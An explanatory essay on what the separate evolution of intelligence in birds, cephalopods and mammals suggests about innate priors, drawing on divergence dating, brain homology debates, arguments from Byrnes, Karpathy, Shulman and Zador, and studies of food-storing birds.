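# What the Separate Evolution of Intelligence in Birds, Cephalopods and Mammals Shows About Innate Priors

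## The question, the three lineages and the basic terms

Crows, parrots and octopuses are the non-mammals best known for solving unfamiliar problems, and their brains are very unlike human brains. Crows count and use tools, and cockatoos, which are parrots, raid booby-trapped garbage cans, according to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*. Hoffmann (2023), in *Fighting human hubris*, cites earlier reports that some captive octopuses seem to work out within minutes that a jet of water will put out a bright aquarium light.

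General learning is learning within an animal's lifetime that works on problems its ancestors did not face. The lines that led to mammals, birds and octopuses separated hundreds of millions of years ago, and biologists disagree about how much of this ability their common ancestors had. So the success of all three can mean that general learning evolves easily, or that it evolved several times through a long process of trial and selection in each line.

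### The family tree

Birds and mammals are both amniotes, the vertebrates that can reproduce away from water. Their lineages split about 320 million years ago, by the usual estimate. This date comes from molecular clocks, which convert the number of DNA differences between living species into years, using dated fossils. *Earliest amniote tracks recalibrate the timeline of tetrapod evolution* (Long, Niedźwiedzki and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 319 million years across 30 recent clock studies, with a range of 309 to 335 million.

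The same paper argues that this date is too young. A sandstone slab from Victoria, Australia, between 359 and 354 million years old, carries five-toed footprints with sharp claws. Nearly all amniotes have claws, and their known extinct relatives just outside the group do not. Long and colleagues therefore think the animal was an early member of the reptile and bird branch, or at least very close to the split, which would move the date back by 35 to 40 million years or more. Their case depends on a single slab and largely on the claws, and a few living frogs and salamanders also have claws or horny toe tips. But the younger date's support from both the clocks and previously known fossils is not fully independent, because the clocks are calibrated with those same fossils. On either date, the two lines separated more than 300 million years ago.

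The last common ancestor of birds and mammals was a lizardlike land animal. It was probably roughly the size of the Australian trackmaker, which measured about 17 cm from hip to shoulder and perhaps 80 cm in all if it had the proportions of a modern water monitor. No trace of the ancestor's brain survives, but it must have had a pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, since all vertebrates have one. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes writes in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026) that researchers generally believe early amniotes had only a simple cortex of about three layers.

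The split between vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish) is far older, and its date is much less certain. Both belong to the Bilateria, the animals with a left and a right side, so the split cannot be older than that group. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* (Carlisle, Yin and colleagues, 2024) dates the origin of the Bilateria to roughly 578 to 568 million years ago and the split between the vertebrate and mollusc lines to between 574 and 553 million years ago. *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals* (Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues, 2026) gives central estimates of 667 to 705 million years for the age of the Bilateria, depending on the calibration.

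The gap of about a hundred million years comes almost entirely from one kind of assumption. A molecular clock needs the oldest fossil of a group and a date before which the group did not exist. Palaeontologists can infer that second date only from rocks that ought to have preserved such animals but contain none. Carlisle and colleagues used two Chinese deposits for this, the Lantian (about 602 million years old) and the Weng'an (about 587 million). Lole Durbin and colleagues respond with a Mongolian deposit that has the same style of preservation as the Weng'an and many of the same microfossils. It formed between 550 and 526 million years ago, when animals certainly existed, yet it also contains no recognisable animals. That is a strong objection to reading much into their absence from the Weng'an rocks. The older dates are still uncertain, because the estimate for the Bilateria moved by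 120 million years when Lole Durbin and colleagues moved the assumed limit by 240 million. Fossils and burrows give a minimum age of about 560 to 555 million years. It is therefore safe to date the octopus split to more than 550 million years ago, while the common figure of 600 million is a round number within a wide range.

Hoffmann writes that the ancestor at that split was something like a small, flattened worm that lived when the largest animals may have been sponges and jellyfish.

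### Three brains, and likeness by descent

In mammals, most of the pallium is neocortex, a sheet of neurons in six layers. In birds, most of it is the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), where the neurons sit in clusters without these layers. The part of the octopus brain most closely tied to learning and memory is the vertical lobe, a set of five ridges at the top of the central brain, packed with very small neurons.

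Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, which have their own sensors for touch and chemicals and their own local control. The central brain can still direct the arms. In one experiment that Hoffmann describes, most of the octopuses managed to reach food by sending an arm through a transparent maze and out of the water, where the chemical sensors were no use and only the eyes could guide it.

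Differences this large raise the question of what the three brains share by descent. Biologists call a trait shared by two species homologous if both inherited it from a common ancestor, and convergent if it evolved separately in lineages whose common ancestor lacked it. The camera-like eyes of octopuses and vertebrates are a standard example of convergence. Whether a trait is homologous or convergent can depend on the level of description. The wings of bats and birds are convergent as wings but homologous as forelimbs. Similarly, a brain region can be old while the circuits inside it are new.

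The argument over birds and mammals has gone on since the 1960s. The neuroanatomist Harvey Karten traced circuits in the bird DVR that resembled those of the neocortex, and concluded in 1969 that both groups had inherited them from a common ancestor. A few decades later, Luis Puelles compared embryos, found that the two structures grow from different parts of the embryonic pallium, and concluded that they had evolved separately. *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium*, a 2014 comparison of chickens and softshell turtles, partly supported Karten's view, with evidence that the common ancestor already had the types of neuron that mammals later arranged in layers. Cell-type studies published in 2025 suggest that the circuits evolved separately, though with some shared genetic machinery.

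With octopuses, the dispute is over whether the wormlike ancestor had a brain or only a nerve net, a diffuse web of neurons without a centre. In the marine worm *Platynereis*, developmental genes mark out the nerve cord in bands that closely match those of vertebrates, which suggests that both inherited a central nervous system from their common ancestor. But several other bilaterians lack this arrangement, and one reading in the 2026 review *Revisiting nerve nets* is that nerve cords condensed out of nets repeatedly, each time using the same ancient developmental genes. *The brain regulatory program predates central nervous system evolution* (2023) gives that reading some support. It found that a sea anemone, which has a nerve net and no brain, has the same stripes of gene activity that divide up the brains of bilaterians. Shared patterning genes are therefore not enough to show that two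 brains are homologous.

There is also evidence that brains had a single origin. *Phylogenetic tracing of midbrain-specific regulatory sequences suggests single origin of eubilaterian brains* (2023) looked for the stretches of DNA that switch on certain genes in the midbrains of both arthropods and vertebrates. It found the complete set only in the branch of animals that have brains, although sea anemones and their relatives have sequences resembling part of it. *Revisiting nerve nets* adds that diffuse nervous systems differ so much in their fine structure that "diffuse" hardly describes one ancestral state. *The anti-neural role of BMP signaling* (2026) describes a possible test, based on the genes that lay out the nerve cord in bands. If these genes pattern the whole outer layer of the body in animals with diffuse nets, that would favour a simple ancestor. If they control only the making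 of neurons, that would favour a centralised ancestor whose descendants sometimes lost the arrangement.

Even if brains arose only once, the worm's brain was probably small, and the big learning centres came later. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whom Hoffmann quotes, calls cephalopods "an independent experiment in the evolution of large brains", and that description holds whether brains arose once or more than once.

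### Priors, and brains that start without knowledge

A prior is anything that evolution builds in before experience and that shapes what an animal learns. The word covers several different things:

- Architecture: which regions a brain has, and how they connect to one another, to the senses and to the muscles.
- The learning rule: how connections between neurons change with activity, and how fast.
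- Initial wiring: connections that already do something useful before any learning. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird feeds directly into one that makes the animal run.
- Reward signals: built-in verdicts on what is good or bad for the animal, which then steer its learning.
- The developmental schedule: when each region matures, and during which sensitive periods it learns most readily.

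Innate priors differ in how narrowly they fit particular tasks or environments, which may be called prior specificity. The mouse's escape circuit serves only escape, while a rule that strengthens whatever connection helped to predict the next event could be useful in almost any task or environment.

Byrnes distinguishes having rich priors from being born with a lot of knowledge. A part of the brain "learns from scratch", as Byrnes uses the term, if its output initially helps the animal no more often than chance would, and becomes useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. A typical example is an artificial neural network that starts with random connection strengths. It may have an elaborate architecture and a strong tendency to learn some patterns sooner than others, but its first outputs are still useless.

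Byrnes stresses that learning from scratch does not require a blank slate, which would have no such built-in structure. The genome can still fix the learning rule, the rule for turning what has been learned into signals, the large-scale architecture, and settings such as the speed of learning in each region. This built-in structure can also be complex. A cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places would count as learning from scratch, so long as none of them did anything useful before it had learned. Of the priors listed above, the definition excludes only useful initial wiring, and only within the region in question.

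The reward signals that train one part of the brain can come from another part. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can evaluate how good a song sounds but has no instructions for singing one. A second region starts from scratch and learns to produce the song by trial and error. The song is innate in any ordinary sense of the word, even though the bird had to learn it.

Byrnes hypothesizes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, including the whole pallium, while the brainstem and hypothalamus do not. He is unsure how many neuroscientists agree. The hypothesis is hard to test on newborns because an apparent skill may be an artefact of the experiment, the infant may have already learned it (possibly in the womb), or the brainstem may be producing it without the cortex. The distinction between parts of the brain that learn from scratch and parts that don't is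 useful whether or not the 90% figure is right.

Not every lasting change in a brain is general learning. Male mice that keep winning fights become more aggressive, through a change in a hypothalamic circuit that Byrnes likens to a counter. Evolution fixed both what the circuit counts and what effect the count has, so adding neurons would not let it learn anything else.

### What a costly search could mean

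Evolutionary search is the trial and selection over generations by which a lineage acquired its priors. The scale of this search can mean the number of trials, the time they took, or the amount of information they left fixed in the genome. Arguments about animal intelligence tend to switch between these meanings without saying so, though two searches that match on one measure can differ by a large factor on another.

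The number of trials in evolution depends on births as well as elapsed time. Each animal born is roughly one trial of a genome, so a species with a million births a year goes through a trillion trials in a million years, while one with a thousand births a year goes through a billion. Long periods can also pass with little relevant change. Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022) found in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* that as few as four major shifts in the relation between brain size and neuron number, over more than 300 million years, may account for the large neuron counts of birds and mammals. Neuron number is only one trait, and the count of shifts doesn't show how many changes to learning rules or reward signals accompanied them. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat the 300 million years since the bird and mammal lineages split as 300 million years of search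 for intelligence.

The amount of information in a genome is different from how hard that information was to find. Suppose that a useful learning rule requires 30 yes-or-no settings. If only the complete combination helps the animal, blind trial needs about a billion attempts on average (2 to the power 30). If each correct setting helps a little by itself, 30 attempts are enough, one for each setting. The genome holds the same 30 bits in both cases. The first search takes longer because it has no useful intermediate stages, and the finished brain may not show whether such stages existed.

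This matters for a popular argument about the neocortex. Byrnes, among others, thinks that all parts of it run more or less the same learning algorithm with different settings, though opinions differ. If Byrnes is right, the genome can describe one design and reuse it many times, so specifying the neocortex may take comparatively little information for its size, but finding that design could still have taken an enormous number of trials.

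There are three main positions on what the separate lineages show. One is that general learning evolves easily, because many different brain designs can support it with little preparation by evolution. The opposing view is that each lineage needed its own long evolutionary search for priors that make learning work in its particular body and surroundings. The third is that the common ancestors had already done much of this search, perhaps by evolving basic forms of learning, and later lineages mostly enlarged and rearranged what they inherited. The answer may differ between pairs of animals, because birds and mammals inherited a pallium from their last common ancestor, while the last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates was a worm that may not have had a brain.

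## The case that general learning is easy to reach

### The comparison with flight

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, compared intelligence with flight. Birds, bats and insects evolved flight separately, so people could see that it was possible long before they built aircraft. Moravec thought that vertebrates and cephalopods offer similar evidence about intelligence. He believed their common ancestor resembled a hydra, a small relative of the jellyfish with a simple nerve net, and inferred that their large brains and image-forming eyes evolved separately. He counted birds as another separate case because some of their best learning depends on forebrain regions that he believed mammals lack. These cases suggested to him that intelligence is easier to construct than people sometimes assume.

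Moravec also explained how evolution could produce complicated designs without an impossible number of trials. If evolution had to find the best arrangement of all the parts at once, the number of trials would grow exponentially with the number of parts. If some parts first form a useful unit, and such units then combine into larger ones, the number grows exponentially only with the size of each stage, and linearly with the number of stages. With the 30 yes-or-no settings imagined earlier, six stages of five settings take about 32 trials each, so the total is fewer than 200 instead of a billion. The saving depends on each stage being useful by itself, and the result will probably be less efficient than the best possible design.

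The comparison with flight has a weakness. Birds and bats both evolved wings from inherited forelimbs, but insects evolved them without any such limb, so insects are better evidence that animals can reach flight from very different starting points. Octopuses are in a similar position to insects, because they lack the pallium that birds and mammals both inherited.

General learning could also be hard to reach even if it evolved more than once. *Primates vs birds*, by the research group AI Impacts, points out that if bird and primate brains worked equally well, brains could still be very hard to get right, and evolution might have hit on two independent solutions. Equal performance would show that more than one arrangement of neural tissue works. To judge whether general learning is easy to reach, one would also need to know how many other lineages could have gained from it but never evolved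 it.

Moravec's paper was mainly about computers, which he thought were far too slow for human-level intelligence. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), from the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, disputes a related paper by Moravec, arguing that even a billion times more processing power might not be enough without better ideas. Similarly, extra neurons help an animal only if its brain's design lets it use them.

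### Why so few animals have large brains

If general learning is easy to evolve, it is odd that only humans developed science and technology. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel attributes an explanation to two earlier guests, the writer Gwern Branwen and the researcher Carl Shulman. In their account, primates have a scalable learning algorithm, one that works better as the brain grows. Birds evolved one too, but a bird with a much bigger brain would, in Patel's words, "just collapse out of the air". Early humans had a niche that rewarded each small increase in brain size. Their hands made it worthwhile to learn to use tools, and they could do part of their digestion outside the body, which left more energy for the brain.

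Moravec had already described flight as limiting the size of birds. Strictly speaking, flight limits the brain's weight, not its number of neurons. AI Impacts' *Investigation into the relationship between neuron count and intelligence* suggests that the burden of extra bulk probably forced bird neurons to become smaller and more tightly packed. Flight may therefore have both kept bird brains small and made them more efficient.

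Shulman's own argument, from a June 2023 interview with Patel, applies to animals in general. He cites octopuses as a case of convergence and finds no compelling evidence of a hard step (an evolutionary change so unlikely that it would happen on few planets) between a cephalopod and a human. He thinks sheer quantity explains much of what is different about humans. The human brain is more than three times as large as a chimpanzee's, and a longer childhood gives it more time to learn. Most species stop far short of this because a larger brain uses energy that could go into digestion, the immune system or reproduction. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and uses around 20% of its energy, according to American Scientist's *Bird Brain Evolution*.

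A long childhood can reduce an animal's evolutionary fitness even more than a large brain does. In Shulman's example, a small mammal or lizard has a 50% chance of dying every few months. If that period is three months, half of the animals live long enough to use a skill that takes three months to learn. If the skill takes thirty months, only about one in a thousand (2 to the power −10) survives the ten periods needed to learn it, so making the learning period ten times longer cuts the number of animals that benefit by a factor of about 500.

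Shulman thinks humans escaped this trap because their niche reinforced itself. Language and technology increased what a large brain could learn from other people, and hunting and cooking supplied the energy to run it. Whales have very large brains, but without hands they cannot use them in many of the ways that would make up for the energy a brain consumes. Some other primates use tools, such as the capuchin monkeys that smash clams open with rocks, but they do not actively teach one another, so their groups easily lose what one member has discovered. Small human populations can lose skills too, as the Tasmanians lost some fishing techniques.

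Shulman argues that even in humans, the benefits of a bigger brain are modest. Among people today, brain size and cognitive ability correlate at about 0.25 to 0.3. He roughly estimates that doubling the brain's size would raise ability by two standard deviations and increase the brain's share of the body's energy from about 20% to 40%. That is a long extrapolation, because no healthy person has a brain twice the normal size, and a correlation between people does not show what enlarging a brain would do. Still, the estimate makes it less surprising that natural selection did not push brain size much further.

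These drawbacks can explain why large brains are rare even if a good learning algorithm is common. They do not show that birds have such an algorithm, or that a crow's brain would keep improving if it grew to the size of a chimpanzee's.

### Wiring in and learning

In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, Branwen gives another reason why general learning could be rare without being hard to evolve. He thinks of intelligence as a search through many small programs for ones that solve the problem at hand. With enough generations, evolution could build any such program into the genes, and the animal would have the solution from birth. Learning the same thing takes longer, uses more energy and sometimes fails. So Branwen expects general learning to be hard to evolve where the niche is static, where intelligence takes a lot of resources or where lives are short.

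Suppose, using invented numbers, that an animal gains 10 units of energy by finding food the right way, and uses 3 units to learn how. An animal that learns always ends up with 7. An animal born knowing the method uses no energy to learn it, but gains the 10 units only if the method still suits its surroundings. If the method works in 90% of generations, the innate version yields 9 units on average and beats learning. If it works in 60%, it yields 6, and learning wins. The two are equal at 70%. Learning also loses if conditions change so fast that what an animal learned last week is useless today.

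Patel described Branwen's conclusion as "a very tight line": a problem must be important enough to be worth solving, but not so constant that genes can encode the solution. Karpathy, an AI researcher, replied that intelligence therefore needs environments that change rapidly and unpredictably.

Many old lineages seem to have managed well without general learning. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, notes that horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years and sharks for over 400 million, and argues that general intelligence is wasteful in stable surroundings. Their survival shows that general learning is often unnecessary, which fits Branwen's account, but it is not evidence about how hard general learning is to evolve when an animal needs it. Klotz also cites a 2007 finding by Sol and colleagues that birds with relatively large brains have lower death rates in the wild.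 Perhaps large brains help birds cope with new problems. But by Shulman's argument, long lives could also favor the evolution of large brains, because long-lived birds have more time to benefit from learning.

Branwen's reasoning is compatible with a general learner having many innate priors. Most problems have parts that stay the same and parts that change. For instance, an animal can inherit a taste for shellfish but still have to learn how to open each kind. The balance between innate and learned behavior may therefore differ between parts of a problem as well as between species.

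### Cephalopods as a test

Cephalopods are hard to reconcile with the view that short lives discourage learning. *Grow Smart and Die Young* (Amodio, Boeckle and colleagues, 2019) reports that they typically live from six months to two years, compared with more than 15 years for the crow family and more than 40 for apes. Cephalopods also get no parental care, appear to form no lasting social bonds and face heavy predation. Yet they have large brains for their size and behave flexibly.

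Amodio and colleagues trace the short lives and the flexible behaviour to the loss of the shell. About 530 million years ago, the protective shell of a group of snail-like molluscs became a buoyancy device. Comparison with the nautilus, the only living cephalopod with an external shell, suggests that arms and a centralised brain appeared at around the same time. About 275 million years ago, the ancestors of squid and cuttlefish moved the shell inside the body, and the ancestors of octopuses lost it. These changes exposed them to more predators, and an animal likely to be eaten soon does better by breeding early than by investing in a long life. The changes also let them move into new habitats, where finding food and avoiding predators required more flexibility. South African common octopuses eat more than 35 species. Young cuttlefish display false eyespots to predators that hunt by sight,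 but flee at once from those that hunt by chemical cues.

Good evidence links predators to short lives. Nautiluses live for up to 20 years and breed several times. Vampire squid, which live at depths where predators are scarce, also breed more than once, and one deep-sea octopus broods its eggs for more than 50 months. The link between predators and intelligence is weaker. Several groups of opisthobranchs, the molluscs that include sea slugs, also lost their shells and evolved fast lives but did not evolve large brains. Many protect themselves with poisons or camouflage.

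Amodio and colleagues suggest that cephalopods already had relatively complex brains when they lost their shells, and so could evolve still larger ones in response to the danger. Mollo, Amodeo and Ghiselin (2019), in *Can Intelligence Gradually Evolve in a Shell?*, argue instead that intelligence evolved before the shell disappeared, and that molluscs need other defences before they can lose a shell. Amodio and colleagues rejected both points in a reply. But even in their account, a demanding niche led to intelligence only in a lineage whose brain was already fairly complex, which fits less well with the idea that general learning takes little preparation.

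Octopuses are consistent with Shulman's arithmetic if they learn quickly. If half of them died every three months, a skill that took three days to learn would lose only about 2% of the learners before they could use it. High mortality selects against long periods of learning much more than against learning itself. Octopuses may also have more innate behaviour than they appear to. Amodio and colleagues warn that simple mechanisms can produce flexible behaviour, and that researchers have rarely tested which mechanisms cephalopods use.

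Octopuses therefore give some support to the view that general learning is easy to reach, since they seem to have evolved it under conditions that should have discouraged it. They also make the niche explanation less informative, because heavy predation is now taken to hinder intelligence in mice but favour it in octopuses.

### Why the algorithm might be simple

The niche explanation assumes that several lineages could find a good learning algorithm. Byrnes gives a reason to expect such an algorithm to be simple. A part of the brain that learns from scratch has to rely on broad regularities. For example, patterns tend to recur and are often confined to a small region of space and time, and things are often made of other things. Humans invented quantum mechanics, which is unlike anything their ancestors encountered. Byrnes can see how a learner built on such general principles could eventually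 invent it, but not how a collection of special-purpose tricks could.

He accepts that the architecture around the algorithm may be complicated, and cites a study that distinguishes 180 areas in the human cortex. But infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage, so he thinks human intelligence doesn't require all of this complexity, and some of it may only speed up learning.

Part of the machinery may also need very little genetic information. In pattern separation, a layer of many tiny neurons combines incoming signals in many different ways, and the next layer learns which combinations are useful. Byrnes thinks the mixing is random at a small scale. A genome of less than one gigabyte could hardly specify every connection of the 50 billion such neurons in the human cerebellum, and the corresponding connections differ even between genetically identical fruit flies. If he is right, evolution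 had to find only the general arrangement, and the detailed connections could be random.

Byrnes's evidence that the cortex learns from scratch comes from its fairly uniform structure, from newborns and from pattern separation. He uses the simplicity argument to estimate how hard it will be for scientists to reverse-engineer the brain. Neither argument relies on convergence. Evolution might have needed a long search to find even a simple algorithm because, unlike scientists, it had no working example to start from.

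Jacob Cannell's 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* defends a similar view. It contrasts this view with evolved modularity, a popular hypothesis in evolutionary psychology that the mind is largely a collection of mechanisms that evolved for particular tasks. Cannell has also argued that primates, whales, elephants, birds and octopuses converged on similar learning architectures, and that such an architecture is probably no more complex than a heart or a good eye. But primates, whales and elephants inherited the same basic cortex, so they count as one example of the architecture even though they are three examples of large brains. The independent evidence of convergence comes from octopuses and possibly birds, depending on how much of the pallium's circuitry birds and mammals inherited from their common ancestor.

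Branwen does not believe in a master algorithm. He thinks a large brain is a huge collection of small solutions to particular problems, and a more intelligent brain has more computing power for finding them. But he and Cannell agree that the brain acquires most of these solutions during life, so evolution had to supply a way to find them.

### The argument from timing

Patel also suggests the algorithm must have been easy to find because it appeared so early. He cites AI researcher Richard Sutton's remark that anyone who could build a squirrel's intelligence would be most of the way to artificial general intelligence. Patel says "we got to squirrel intelligence right after the Cambrian explosion," as soon as there was enough oxygen. He is not sure how much follows from this.

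The dates are wrong. Klotz dates the Cambrian explosion, when animal body plans rapidly diversified, to about 540 million years ago. Mammals appeared some 300 million years later, and squirrels much later still. Even the last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived roughly 200 million years after the explosion.

A weaker and more plausible claim is that simple associative learning, in which an animal learns that one event or action predicts another, existed by about the time of the Cambrian explosion. Insects, molluscs and vertebrates can all do this today, and their lineages had separated by then. If they inherited the ability from a common ancestor, it must be at least that old. But that would also be evidence that part of what later intelligence required had already evolved in their ancestors. Either way, the early appearance of associative learning does not show that the abilities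 of a squirrel or a crow were easy to evolve from it.

Karpathy made a more careful argument based on timing. For about two billion years, life consisted of bacteria and similar single cells, which suggests that the step to complex cells was very hard. He knows of no similarly long delay between the first animals and intelligent ones. Animals have existed for only about a tenth of the Earth's history, so he thinks their intelligence is "maybe" not "too tricky" to evolve, though he still finds it surprising that any species went on to accumulate culture. The timing makes it somewhat less probable that intelligence required an extremely unlikely step, but it is compatible with a search that took hundreds of millions of years.

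### What would test the niche explanation

The main objection to the niche explanation is that it can account for any absence of high intelligence. It can say that birds could not carry the weight of a larger brain, that whales had no hands and that mice died too soon. If an animal escapes one of these limits and still does not become more intelligent, a defender can name another. Ostriches and penguins gave up flight tens of millions of years ago, and neither is known for solving problems as crows do. Moravec thought that penguins might one day become fully aquatic and evolve along the lines of the great whales. If they never do, a defender can still say that a larger brain would not have helped them live as they did.

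To test the explanation, its defenders would have to say in advance which constraint is holding a species back, then compare close relatives that differ in that constraint. For flight, the best comparison is between flightless birds and their nearest flying relatives, especially in groups that already learn well. The kakapo, a heavy flightless parrot from New Zealand, is an obvious candidate. Researchers would also need a separate measure of how useful learning is in its habitat, such as how difficult its food is to extract or how much the supply varies from year to year. Otherwise, a small brain in the kakapo could again be attributed to an undemanding niche.

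Cephalopods allow a sharper test because two versions of the niche explanation predict opposite results. If high mortality holds learning back, as Shulman argues, octopuses with long lives and few predators should learn better than octopuses in dangerous waters. If predators were a main cause of cephalopod intelligence, as Amodio and colleagues suggest, the octopuses with few predators should learn worse. Amodio and colleagues propose comparing the brains and behaviour of species or populations that face different levels of predation. The comparison would have to account for differences in diet and habitat, since the deep sea differs from a reef in much more than its predators.

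These comparisons would show what makes learning advantageous, but only indirectly how hard it is to evolve. Breeding experiments could test that difficulty more directly. Researchers could keep a short-lived animal for many generations in surroundings where the signs of food change with every generation. If only the drawbacks of learning keep it limited, it should improve quickly under these conditions and decline again once the signs stay constant. But the animal would already be able to learn at the start, so the experiment could not show how hard it was for that ability to first evolve.

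## The case that each lineage needed its own long search

The opposing view starts from how much animals can do before they have had time to learn. In his October 2025 conversation with Patel, Karpathy gave the example of the zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth. It has had almost no practice, so evolution must have built in most of the skill. Selection shapes the brain over many generations, a process Karpathy calls the "outer loop of evolution", and learning within a lifetime works with whatever selection has supplied. He thinks that much of what looks like learning in animals is closer to the brain maturing, and that learning from rewards mostly serves motor skills rather than problem-solving.

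Karpathy was explaining why he distrusts comparisons between animals and AI. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of internet text, which gives it starting knowledge and skills. He calls this "crappy evolution", a crude substitute that engineers can carry out. Patel objected that the genome cannot list every connection in a brain, so evolution must supply a way of finding knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. Karpathy largely agreed. He said there must be "some miraculous compression" and that the genes encode learning algorithms that do part of the learning during life. The zebra therefore shows that evolution can build in a difficult skill, but not that the ability to learn new ones took an equally long search.

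Karpathy also mentioned contrary evidence. Ravens are extremely clever, and their brain parts are quite distinct from those of humans. He took this as a "slight indication" that intelligence arose a few times and is less rare than he would otherwise expect. His two points could both be right if each lineage needed a long search but such searches often succeed.

### Why a learner needs priors

*A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome rather than from clever learning algorithms. For example, closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and pups raised by a mother of another species still dig like their biological parents.

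Like Branwen, Zador argues that innate skill beats learning when both lead to equally capable adults. In his example, a species that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth outcompetes one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up.

There is also a theoretical argument, which starts from the no-free-lunch theorem that no learning method works well on every possible kind of data. A method succeeds only where its built-in assumptions roughly fit the world, and an animal has little time to correct bad ones through learning. Squirrels, for example, jump between trees within months of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt.

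Zador also calculates that listing the 100 trillion connections in a human brain would take 3.7 million billion bits, since picking out one target among 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, worth two bits each, which is some 600,000 times too few. A roundworm with 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections would need fewer than 60,000 bits by the same method, and its wiring is in fact largely the same in every individual. In large brains, the genes can hold only rules for wiring, and evolution had to search for these rules.

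The case for a separate search in each lineage requires one more premise, that the most useful assumptions depend on the animal's body and surroundings. An octopus has to control eight boneless arms, while a crow has to land on a branch in the wind. If their learning relies on priors about such things, neither could have used the other's. But the no-free-lunch theorem shows only that learning needs priors, not how specific they have to be. A learner that relied only on the broad regularities Byrnes describes would also satisfy the theorem, and several lineages could share its design.

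### Built-in goals for learning

Evolution may have built its most specific priors into what the brain learns to do rather than how it learns. Adam Marblestone, a former member of Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, proposes this in Patel's December 2025 interview, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. He suggests that these priors take the form of loss functions. A loss function measures how wrong a learning system's output is, and the system learns by making changes that reduce this error. AI engineers generally use simple loss functions, such as how badly a model predicted the next word. Marblestone's hunch is that evolution produced many complicated ones for different brain areas, and that they turn on at different stages of development, together forming a kind of curriculum.

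In an example from Byrnes's theory of the brain, an innate circuit makes a person flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards the body. Another part of the brain learns to predict the flinch from everything the person knows, so it comes to respond even to the word "spider". Evolution had to supply only the crude detector and the arrangement that trains the predictor. Patel pointed out that this would help explain how such a small genome can be enough, since a reward function can be a single line of code and a thousand such lines take up very little space.

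Marblestone's evidence comes from surveys of cell types in the mouse brain, which found far more kinds of unusual cells in the regions thought to generate reflexes and rewards than in the cortex. He explains that neurons can connect without learning only if genes mark them with the right proteins, which requires distinct cell types, while a region that learns can repeat the same few types many times. The surveys suggest that the genome contains a lot of information for building innate circuits. But researchers do not yet know what most of the unusual cells do, and a cell that triggers a reflex may play no part in training the cortex.

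If Marblestone is right, each lineage had to find its own goals for learning, since a crow and a zebra need to care about different things. The learning algorithm could still be general and old. He leans towards thinking that the potential for human abilities was already present in the mammalian cortex, and that what changed was the incentive to enlarge it and connect it to new social instincts. His hypothesis supports a separate search for learning goals more than one for learning algorithms.

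### Food-storing birds

Biologists can test a version of this view on living species. Adaptive specialisation is the idea that animals evolve separate learning abilities, each fitted to their way of life. Sherry (1999) argues in *Adaptive specialisations of memory in birds* that separate abilities evolve because a single memory system could not meet conflicting demands. Many songbirds learn songs only during sensitive periods and retain only some of the songs they hear. Those restrictions suit song learning but would handicap a bird that has to remember where it hid its food.

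The black-capped chickadee, a small North American bird, hides food in thousands of places and can remember individual ones for at least several weeks. This memory depends on the hippocampus, a brain region important for spatial memory in both birds and mammals. Chickadees with a damaged hippocampus still hid seeds and searched for them at the normal rate, but found them no more often than they would by chance. In another experiment, some chickadees learned which six of 72 holes always contained food, and others learned that a card of a certain colour marked the food wherever it was. Damage to the hippocampus impaired the first group but did not affect the second group's choice of cards.

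These experiments show that spatial memory is a partly separate system. Researchers compare species to find out whether ecology shaped it. *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae* (Brodin, 2025) compares ten species of the tit and chickadee family. The hippocampus averages 2.25 cubic millimetres per gram of body weight in highly specialised food storers, 1.17 in moderate ones and 1.04 in species that store nothing.

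Cowbirds provide a neater test. Female brown-headed cowbirds lay their eggs in other birds' nests and search for these nests without the males' help. Sherry and colleagues found that the females have a larger hippocampus than the males, relative to the rest of the forebrain. Another team then predicted that, of three South American species, only the shiny cowbird would show the same sex difference, because its females also search alone. Male and female screaming cowbirds search together, and bay-winged cowbirds raise their own young. All three predictions were correct.

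A larger hippocampus should bring better spatial memory, but the evidence for this is weaker. *The role of the avian hippocampus in spatial memory* (Macphail, 2002) discusses 11 experiments in which tits found food in a room and later had to return to it. In seven of them, the food was in plain view at first, and storing and non-storing species did equally well. In the other four, the birds had to search for the food, and the storers did better. But the non-storers' mistakes were mostly return visits to places they had already found empty. Macphail concludes that they remembered the locations just as well but were worse at avoiding the useless ones. The results for crows and jays were no clearer. Clark's nutcracker, which depends most on stored food, came first of three species in one maze-like test, second in another and last in a third.

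Macphail concedes that he cannot otherwise explain why food storers have a larger hippocampus. Part of the answer may be that the advantage is narrow. In *A larger hippocampus is associated with longer-lasting spatial memory*, Biegler, McGregor and colleagues found that coal tits, which store food, remembered locations for longer than great tits, which do not. But the coal tits did not remember locations more precisely or remember more of them at once. Sherry notes that experience also contributes, because storing food makes the hippocampus grow.

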